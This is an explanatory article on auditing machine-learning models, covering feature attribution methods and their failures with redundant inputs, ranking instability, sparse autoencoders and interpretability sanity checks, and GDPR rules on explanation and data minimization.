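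Their results on Boston house prices show how large the errors can be. The data cover 506 areas. For a regression with interaction terms, freely permuting one zoning variable added about 220 to the squared error. Predicting the average price everywhere would have given an error of about 84, the variance of the prices, so most of the 220 came from absurd predictions on rows with impossible combinations of values. Restricting the permutation reduced the score to 0.72, though the knockoff version still gave 54. SHAP assigned the tax rate a value of 448 in one area where the price was 8.8, because the calculation included predictions as low as −1,000. A neural network and a random forest trained on the same data were much less affected overall.

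With identical inputs, restricted permutation gives zero for both inputs in all three models. It shuffles the errors made in predicting one input from the other, and here those errors are all zero. The score measures the information that only one input supplies, which is none when the inputs are identical. One of the grid-based scores, an average squared slope, gives 1 and 0 for the model x1, and 0.25 for each input in the model that averages them. This score describes the model's formula instead, as interventional values do. Borgonovo and colleagues acknowledge that impossible rows still distort their other grid-based score.

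### An input that only cancels noise

Suppressor variables cause a different dispute, because the model needs them although they have no relation to the outcome. Suppose one microphone records a voice z plus background hum η, and a second records only the hum:

x1 = z + η, x2 = η.

Suppose one recording is x1 = z + η and a second is x2 = η, where the voice z and the noise η are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The model x1 − x2 recovers the voice exactly. The second recording contains none of the voice, but without it the best linear prediction is x1/2, which has an expected squared error of 0.5.

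When z = 1 and η = −1, the inputs are x1 = 0 and x2 = −1. The interventional values are 0 for x1 and 1 for x2, so all the credit goes to the microphone that recorded no voice. If the signals are normally distributed, conditional values still give that microphone half the credit. Here v is 0 for either input alone and 1 for both together, so each gets 0.5.

Stefan Haufe and colleagues raised this problem in 2014 for models that decode mental states from brain recordings. Neuroscientists were reading the models' weights as maps of the brain regions involved. But a sensor that picks up only noise can get a large weight, and a reader of the map would conclude that the region beneath it takes part in the task. When the goal is to map brain regions, crediting x2 is an error, and Haufe and colleagues want explanations to highlight only inputs that are statistically associated with the outcome.

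People who study the model itself have good reason to disagree. Changing x2 changes the output, so a score of zero would misdescribe the formula. By Kohavi and John's definition, x2 is strongly relevant because it adds information to what x1 supplies. An engineer who unplugged the second microphone because of a zero score would lose half the achievable accuracy.

The disagreement is mostly about what an importance score should mean. The model relies on the second microphone even though that microphone doesn't pick up the voice. A single importance score for each input can't show both facts, but an auditor can report how strongly the input is associated with the outcome alongside how much the model uses it.

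### What a score implies about changing an input

People often read a positive attribution as a sign that raising the input would raise the output, and a zero as a sign that the input has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither conclusion is safe in general, even without redundant inputs. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

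- A complete method gives attributions that add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the prediction minus the average prediction over a set of reference rows.
- A linear method, when applied to a sum of separate functions of each input, gives every input the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Interventional Shapley values have both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference row to the case being explained. Conditional Shapley values are complete but not linear in this sense, since they give x2 half the credit for a model that contains only x1.

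A model with one input shows how the proof works. Suppose the reference rows take the values −1 and 1 equally often, and the case to explain is x = 0. The model outputs 0 at x = 0 and 1 at both reference values. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's output minus its average output on the reference rows, which is 0 − 1 = −1. The model could be rising, falling or flat near 0 and still output 1 at both reference values, so the attribution can't be used to tell which. With one input, this is also true of conditional values.

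The general theorem concerns any test that uses only the attributions to choose between two possible behaviors of the model near a case. Let the specificity be the chance of a correct answer for the worst model with the first behavior, and the sensitivity the same chance for the second. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than guessing without looking at the model.

The theorem requires some reference rows to lie outside the range in question, which is usually true. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine the behavior near the case with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models don't. Attributions do show how a linear model responds.

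A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how trained networks usually behave, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

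The theorem doesn't apply to tests that run the model directly. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the input, and the auditor wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. Trying n random values in that range never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If 2ε/(Lδ) = 0.1, 22 runs are enough for a 90% chance. A bank that wants to tell an applicant whether a higher income would change its decision can therefore just run the model with higher incomes. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for one test of ten pixels.

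### Many equally good models

The three models in the first example all belong to the Rashomon set of equally good models. As Borgonovo and colleagues explain, Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed in 2019 that analysts consider an input's importance across this whole set. This gives a range from the lowest to the highest importance the input has in any good model.

For identical inputs and linear models without negative weights, the permutation score of x1 ranges from 0 to 2. The range stays wide when the inputs are not quite identical. If the outcome equals x1 and the correlation is 0.99, the best model without x1 has a squared error of 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02. Among models with up to that much error, the range still starts at 0 and reaches at least 2. In the four-column table, by contrast, shuffling the savings column lowers every perfect model's accuracy by 25 percentage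 points, so all of them depend on it. The range shows how much accurate models can differ in their reliance on an input, which no single model can show, but computing it for a deep network means searching an enormous set of possible models.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned the same observation into a theorem about rankings. Write φ_j(f) for the overall importance of input j in model f. They consider three properties that people might want from a ranking of inputs:

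- It is faithful if it places j above k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it orders every pair, with no ties.

Suppose x1 is more important in model f and x2 is more important in model f′. Then no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. A complete ranking must place one of the two inputs above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. If x1 is first, the ranking is not faithful to f′, and if x2 is first, it is not faithful to f.

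A machine-checked version in the proof assistant Lean confirms that the proof is correct and needs only the two models. Its scope is limited, though. Two models that rely on different inputs should have different rankings, so the contradiction arises only if one ranking has to describe both. A bank that asks which column its current network uses doesn't need a ranking that is stable across training runs, but a scientist who publishes a list of key predictors does, because readers will assume that another run would produce the same list.

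Conditional Shapley values avoid the contradiction for exact copies because they are always equal for both copies. But suppose the inputs are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. At x1 = x2 = 1, the model that outputs x1 gets values of 0.55 for x1 and 0.45 for x2, and the model that outputs x2 gets the reverse. The gap is much smaller than with interventional values, but the two models still rank the inputs in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues report that switching to conditional values doesn't help when two inputs have equal effects, though they acknowledge that the SHAP software setting they used does not compute conditional values exactly.

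### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each, with different random seeds, and ranked the inputs by average absolute SHAP value. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of the models ranked at least one correlated pair in the opposite order from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% among those with 20 or more.

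A table with thousands of pairs can easily meet the threshold of one flipping pair, and the count includes pairs in which neither input matters much. The survey's suggestion that the true rate is higher has little support, because it gives two incompatible figures for its power to detect instability, 60% and 32%. The result is best read as evidence that analysts of wide tables should expect some flips.

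Two inputs can be highly correlated without their order of importance flipping. In a table of 32,581 loans, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order never flipped. In a table of tumor measurements, perimeter and area had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons. A simulated lender had five correlated income columns, such as salary and bonus. For 43.2% of its 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for the rejection would have depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

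The SHAP results for neural networks come only from the tumor table. Across 20 networks, 380 of the 435 pairs of inputs were unstable, compared with 162 for boosted trees. Because SHAP relies on random samples for networks, Caraker and colleagues checked whether the calculation itself caused the instability. When they repeated it 20 times on a single network, only 47 pairs were unstable, and larger samples reduced that to 18, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks. But the different seeds also changed which rows the researchers used for training and testing. When they held these rows fixed for boosted trees, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102, so the figure for networks is probably too high as well. They also fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, with five seeds and ranked the words of test sentences by attention weight. The order was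 unstable for 14.5% of neighboring pairs, a result they call preliminary.

They also derive how unequally a boosted-tree model should treat two correlated inputs. Each new tree corrects the remaining errors, so once the model has used one input, only the part of the other that the first can't predict is still useful. That part has variance 1 − ρ². The input used first should therefore be

1/(1 − ρ²)

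times as important as the other. Unlike the theorem about rankings, this formula rests on additional axioms. One makes importance proportional to the number of times the trees split on an input, and another fixes how many splits each input gets.

Those axioms describe real models poorly. At ρ = 0.95, the formula predicts a ratio of 10.26, but the measured ratio of splits was 2.16 for trees with a single split and 1.32 for trees of depth 3. A version with a fitted constant, 1/(1 − 0.6ρ²), matches the single-split trees well. Lean verified only that the formula follows from the axioms. The instability doesn't depend on the axioms.

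### Averages, ties and groups

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to give up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different seeds, averages each input's importance and reports a tie when the averages are too close to separate. If half of the models in the first example use x1 and half use x2, both inputs average 0.5 and the report lists them as tied. An analyst can test a pair with

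Z = |mean difference| / (s/√M),

where M is the number of models and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores. The method treats a pair as tied if Z is below 1.96.

The closer two inputs are in importance, the more models are needed to rank them reliably. To keep flips below 5%, the number of models M must be about 2.71·s²/Δ², where Δ is the true difference in importance. For perimeter and area in the tumor table, Δ is about 0.15 times s, which requires 120 models. Averages over 25 models still flipped in 29.8% of comparisons. The reported rate of zero at 50 models is probably an artifact, since the researchers had trained only 50 models and any two sets of 50 would be the same. Inputs that appear tied may also separate later, because even a tiny difference becomes detectable with enough models.

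A more basic limitation is that the average describes a training procedure, not the model in use. If the bank has deployed the model x1, a report of 0.5 and 0.5 does not show that every prediction depends on the supplier of x1. When someone needs to examine the deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend showing its scores next to the average, with a warning about instability. They also claim that every method either describes a single model or averages over many and reports ties. They say this claim does not cover methods that report intervals or probabilities, so the ranges of Fisher, Rudin and Dominici remain a third option.

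Group attribution scores redundant inputs together instead of dividing importance among them. In the first example, the pair has an interventional value of 1 in all three models. Permuting both inputs as a block adds 2 to the squared error, and removing both adds 1. These results also hold for the model 3x1 − 2x2, whose inputs had extreme scores when scored separately. Grouping also resolves the ambiguity in the microphone example, because the pair's value is always z, the voice itself.

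Aas and colleagues proposed combining the Shapley values of dependent inputs in this way, and *groupShapley* (2021) calculates values for whole groups. Grouping also reduces computation, because a hundred columns in 30 groups leave 2^30 sets to consider, about a billion, instead of 2^100. It needs no extra models, so a bank can apply it to the network it already uses.

A group score can't be used to determine which supplier the bank's network depends on, or whether a forbidden column in the group has any influence of its own. Groups are also hard to define when inputs are only partly redundant. If x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.8, and so do x2 and x3, the correlation between x1 and x3 can be as low as 0.28, but a rule that links every strongly correlated pair would still group all three. In the tumor table, Caraker and colleagues found that 69% of all pairs of columns shared a group, about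 what a single group of 25 of the 30 columns would produce. The score of such a group is stable, but it shows little more than that the measurements as a whole predict the diagnosis.

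## Can the features inside a network be audited instead?

A score for income or age is useful because people know what those inputs measure, but a score for one pixel of a photograph, or for the word "did" in a question, explains much less. For images and text, the network's learned features are more promising units to audit. An auditor has to find them first, because a layer outputs a long list of unlabeled numbers.

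### Why single neurons are poor units

Each number in the list comes from one neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, shows a neuron in an image network that responds at different levels of activity to windmills, closets and amusement parks.

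The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three concepts that rarely occur together. It can give each one its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

windmill (1, 0), closet (−0.5, 0.87), amusement park (−0.5, −0.87).

The two values together identify the concept, but −0.5 in the first neuron alone could mean a closet or an amusement park. Some researchers dispute that single neurons are this hard to interpret. In November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire reported that plain-language descriptions of single neurons could predict with 95% accuracy when those neurons fire.

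### Rewriting a layer as a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites a layer's output as a few active features from a large dictionary. Given the output x, it calculates

z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec,

where f sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one dictionary feature, z lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss as the average over many outputs of

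‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty from the two-weight model, applied here to the activations.

For example, suppose x = (3, 4) and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can reconstruct x with activations of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. The third can reconstruct it alone with an activation of 5, at a penalty of 5λ, so training favors the single feature. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

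People name a dictionary feature by reading the texts that activate it most, but they have to choose the concepts in a concept bottleneck before training.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such dictionaries to audit and repair a classifier. It had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but its training data contained only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession were redundant, like color and shape in the photographs of dark dogs and light cats. The test data contained all four combinations of gender and profession in equal numbers.

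The classifier was a linear model whose input was the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The audit, which Marks and colleagues call SHIFT, had five steps.

1. Train sparse autoencoders throughout the language model, each with 64 times as many features as the layer has numbers.
2. Estimate the effect of setting each feature to zero,

IE = m(x | feature = 0) − m(x),

where m is the classifier's loss on biography x. Gradients give an approximate answer for all features without a separate run for each. This step selected 67 features.

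3. Read the texts that activate each feature most, and the words whose probabilities change most without it. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women.
4. Set those 55 features to zero.
5. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

On the balanced test data, a classifier that ignores gender should agree with it about half the time.

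| Classifier | Profession correct | Prediction agrees with gender | Accuracy in the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Without the 55 neurons most tied to gender | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Without the 55 features most tied to gender | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
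| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly detected gender. After SHIFT and further training, it did almost as well as one trained on balanced biographies, although its own training data included no male nurses or female professors. For comparison, the researchers used labels from the balanced data to select the 55 neurons and, separately, the 55 features most tied to gender. Features chosen by human judgment, without those labels, gave the same overall accuracy as the features chosen with them, and higher accuracy on the worst group. The researchers also planned to try SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them.

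The test was easier than a real audit because the people judging the features had built the dataset and knew that gender was the misleading cue. They also had balanced data to confirm that the repair worked, which a hospital with X-rays from only two sources would lack. The autoencoders also failed to reconstruct between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's activity, and that missing part could still contain traces of gender.

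### When other parts take over

The second step of SHIFT assumes that removing a feature shows how much the model relies on it. That was fair for the bank's network, which couldn't switch from column B to its copy A without retraining, but inside a large language model, other parts can immediately compensate for the removed feature.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted word. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer's output is swapped for its output on a different prompt. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least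 as large, because damage to one layer can spread to later ones.

Disabling an attention layer, which moves information between words, often made a later attention layer contribute more than before. Some later layers of another type, which normally lower the leading word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer there adds 10 points, disabling it lowers the score by only about 3, so an auditor who relied on ablation would understate the layer's contribution by a factor of more than three.

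McGrath and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a small formula. Let a component pass on its input, x = u, and let the output be y = x + f, where

f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

Normally x supplies the whole output. If someone sets x to zero, f supplies u instead and y doesn't change, so ablation gives x a score of zero.

Earlier researchers had suspected that models develop backups because of dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. This model was trained without dropout, so the cause remains unknown. The experiment tested only whole layers in one model, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether single features also have backups.

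Redundant parts also make explanations ambiguous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a minimal case in which components A and B both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. An explanation using only A predicts every output correctly, as does one using only B or one using both. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the first two are equally small. But setting A to 1 when X is 0 makes the output 1, which an explanation without A can't predict, and the same test on B rules out an explanation without B. An auditor can therefore learn more by giving components wrong values than by only removing them. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which changes will reveal the redundant components.

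Some layers also partly cancel each other's outputs when nobody has interfered. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions of these outputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, neighboring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, which means the second output cancels about a fifth of the first if both are equally long. So a feature that an auditor finds in one layer's output may be largely gone a layer later, before most of the network can use it.

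### Dictionaries that differ from run to run

The dictionary can also mislead an auditor. In a larger dictionary, a general feature may split into several specific ones. A punctuation feature, for example, might become separate features for commas and periods. A specific feature can also absorb a general one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes how a feature for words that start with L can stay inactive on "lion" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word.

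Absorption lowers the L1 penalty. Suppose the model represents "lion" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial letter and one for the animal. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single "lion" feature in the combined direction would need an activation of only √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If an auditor then deleted the feature for words starting with L, the "lion" feature would still contain information about the initial letter. Similarly, deleting a feature for "female" could leave information about gender in features for particular words.

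To test how much dictionaries depend on chance, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, but with different random starting weights. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a layer of Pythia-160M, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30%.

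Training more dictionaries helped only slowly. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear explanations, so an auditor with a single dictionary would probably miss some meaningful features. Older autoencoders with an L1 penalty had more features in common across runs than TopK autoencoders did.

A larger study suggests that the unshared features matter less than one would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. That is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the study used smaller dictionaries and matched features by their decoder weights alone.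 Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

The unstable features were mostly tied to word fragments, capitalization and punctuation. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Together, they covered much the same region of the layer's activity in every run, so the autoencoders seem to divide that region into features in different ways. This favors scoring such features as a group, as with redundant columns, for which no single ranking can be faithful to every model.

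Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these reconstructed the layer about as well as ordinary dictionaries. But good performance does not show that a dictionary is stable, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an autoencoder's functional behavior does not guarantee reproducible features. Repeating the profession audit with new dictionaries might therefore give people a partly different list of features to judge. It would be better to compare the two audits by their effect on accuracy in the four groups.

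### Explanations of untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists studies in which attribution maps, autoencoders and other methods gave plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. One of them, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), found this problem in the automated scores that researchers use to judge dictionary features. *The Dead Salmons* argues that the problem is similar to one in a 2009 experiment, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many tests without correcting for chance.

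The proposed safeguard is a statistical test. An auditor applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomized versions of it, then calculates

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 100 randomized networks, p is 1/101 (about 0.01) if none matches the trained network and 31/101 (about 0.31) if 30 do.

The paper applied this test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property from a layer's activity. At every layer of the language model BERT, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. But the results were not statistically distinguishable from those for 100 randomized versions of BERT at any layer. A random network still gives different words different numbers, so the probe itself can learn which words appear in positive reviews. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on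 BERT's middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

The paper acknowledges that the test is easy to pass. It can reject an explanation that would fit any network, but it can't distinguish between two that fit the trained network, such as one using only A and one using only B. The paper recommends then reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial 100-dimensional activity generated from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Each explained about 71% of the variance, yet three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A rare but harmful cue could therefore be missing from a dictionary that reconstructs the layer well.

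They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the weights at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's behavior, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. One version had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting directions, but such a direction can still have a learned component 0.6 times its length. That may be enough to make it useful, so the comparison is less damning for this version than it looks. Even so, a good interpretability score is weak evidence that the model uses a feature. The profession audit has stronger support because removing the features changed the classifier's errors as intended, but its baselines didn't include a partly random dictionary.

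### Training with mostly zero weights

Another option is to train the network so that its internal features are easier to separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code, described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

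They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of internal units and the weights connecting them) that could still do the task with all other units fixed at their average values. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the units in a circuit severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

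The circuit that selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Understanding another circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. This circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A long list should dilute that average, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that the finding isn't limited to sparse models.

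Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improve this tradeoff, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. Sparsity also doesn't remove all redundancy, since they had to merge some apparently redundant units by hand.

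The 20 tasks were simple, and Gao and colleagues chose them in advance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead sampled individual nonzero weights and asked when each one matters. They deleted a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule f describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

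recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE_0)/ΔCE,

where CE_0 is the intact model's error, CE_f is the error with the weight restored by the rule, and ΔCE is the increase from deleting the weight everywhere. If deletion adds 0.010 to the error and the restored model is only 0.002 worse than the intact one, recovery is 0.8. A rule passed if recovery was at least 0.75, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 0.25, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

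In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the sampled weights had rules that reliably passed on new text. The share was 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia-70M, the model behind the profession classifier. Most nonzero weights therefore remain unexplained even in the sparse models. A passing rule describes when a weight matters but doesn't explain what it does. The method also relies on deleting weights, so it could miss a weight if another part of the model can compensate for its deletion.

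## What the law asks about a model's inputs

A bank that refuses a loan may have to explain the decision to the applicant, and in the European Union it may also have to justify collecting the data. The EU right to an explanation and the US duty to give reasons for refusing credit both concern the inputs that a particular model used, while the EU's data minimization rule concerns the inputs that the task needs. Showing that an input is associated with default isn't enough under any of these rules.

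### The right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her suggested very good credit, according to the Vienna court that heard her case.

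An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose the woman's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The Court of Justice instead required the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that let her understand which of her data it had used. A company must give such an explanation even if its model is complex. Disclosing a complex formula or describing every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

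The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank can work this out by running its network with altered inputs, but the Court did not specify whether related inputs should change together. In the four-column table, the network that outputs B × C ignores column A (lost job) and uses its copy, B. Changing A alone would suggest that losing a job makes no difference. An applicant has only one employment status, so the bank has to change both columns to give a truthful answer.

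The right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, summarizes an earlier judgment that extended this to credit scores if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. A company that cites trade secrets to refuse an explanation has to give the allegedly secret information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

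### Auditing for data minimization

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. Many models probably do not meet this requirement. *Access Denied* (2025) notes that deployed models commonly include many predictors when the few strongest would perform about as well.

*Tools for responsible decision-making in machine learning* (Rastegarpanah, 2021) develops two ways to test compliance with the rule. The first, called "need to know", depends on how accurately a classifier could predict with fewer inputs. This can be tested by removing inputs and retraining the model, but an outside auditor usually can't retrain it. The second depends on how often the existing model's predictions change when an input's real values are replaced. *Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance*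 (Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella, 2021) turns this second test into an audit that requires only the ability to query the model.

1. Choose an input j and a constant b from its possible values.
2. Pick a person at random, replace their value of input j with b, and check whether the model's prediction changes. Repeat this to estimate

β_j(b) = P(f(x) ≠ f(x with x_j = b)).

3. Do the same for every other combination of input and constant.
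4. Choose a level β, such as 1%. The model satisfies data minimization at that level if no combination has a β_j(b) below β.

Because the auditor sees only a sample, the verdict needs a margin for error. After S changed and F unchanged predictions, the auditor's estimate of β_j(b) is a Beta(½ + S, ½ + F) distribution. Let L_j(b) be the probability that this distribution assigns to values below β. The model passes with confidence α if

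Σ L_j(b) ≤ 1 − α,

where the sum runs over all combinations, because the chance that at least one is below β can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The model fails if any single L_j(b) is at least α. Otherwise the auditor needs more queries. For example, if replacing the coin toss N with a constant changes none of about 190 predictions, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true frequency is below 1%, and the model fails.

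For a model that predicted income from five inputs in census data, testing every combination on every person took 14.2 million queries. Rastegarpanah and colleagues' strategies focus on the combinations most likely to decide the result, and reached the same guarantee with less than 5% of the queries. All three models in their main tests passed at the 1% level. The census model failed every time the researchers added an input that it ignored.

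Like removing columns one at a time, this audit can flag both copies of an input as unnecessary when only one can be dropped. If A and B are copies, and a network predicts default when C equals 1 and either A or B equals 1, then fixing A or B alone at 0 changes no predictions, but fixing both does. Rastegarpanah and colleagues leave combinations of inputs to future work.

A model can also pass the audit with an input that the task doesn't need. If a network had learned chance patterns in the coin toss N, and fixing N changed 2% of its predictions, an audit at the 1% level would count N as necessary. It would also count the letters on DeGrave and colleagues' X-rays as necessary. The audit can show that a company collects data its model barely uses, but to show that the remaining data are necessary for the purpose, someone has to retrain the model without them.

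### Collecting less from each person

Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, asked how much each person has to disclose to a model that is already trained. In their example, a lender calculates

Job − 0.5·Location + 0.5·Income,

where every input lies between −1 and 1, and approves the loan if the result is at least 0. The lender already knows the applicant's job. If Job is 1, the result is between 0 and 2 whatever the other values are, so the lender can approve the loan without asking for them. If Job is −0.9, the result could be positive or negative. But once the applicant discloses a Location of 1, it can't exceed −0.9, and the lender can refuse without asking about income.

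A set of disclosed inputs is a core feature set if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the undisclosed values would not change the model's prediction. Tran and Fioretto's algorithm selects one input at a time for a person to disclose, each time picking the one expected to reduce uncertainty about the prediction most, and stops when the disclosed inputs form a core feature set. It estimates the undisclosed values from their correlations with the disclosed ones, so a person who has disclosed a monthly salary may not have to disclose an annual one.

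They conclude that people may need to disclose as little as 10% of their information. In tests on neural networks with δ = 0, users disclosed less than half of their sensitive inputs, and in the best case 90% fewer, with a small loss of accuracy. These percentages count only the sensitive inputs, since the method treats the others as already known. The algorithm tries to reproduce the model's prediction, so people may still have to disclose an input that the model uses needlessly.

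Asking different people for different inputs raises a fairness problem. Rastegarpanah showed that an optimal classifier generally can't satisfy three conditions at once: using only the inputs it needs, using the same inputs for everyone, and being equally accurate for different groups.

### Switching inputs off

If an audit finds that a network uses an unnecessary input, its owner would normally remove the input and retrain. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2025), in *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators*, trained a second network to edit the first one directly. The editor receives a network's weights and returns new weights, together with a mask that has a value m_i between 0 (off) and 1 (on) for each input. During training, it minimizes

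D(original, edited) + λ·Σ m_i,

where D measures how much the two networks' predictions differ. A larger λ switches off more inputs.

On two standard datasets, census incomes and bank marketing, the edited networks stayed closer to the originals than networks retrained on the columns with the highest permutation importance. An edit took 0.03 seconds, compared with about 32 seconds for selecting columns and retraining. The editing time excludes training the editor, which requires a collection of networks for the same task. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested only small networks on tabular data, and they recommend that people review every edit.

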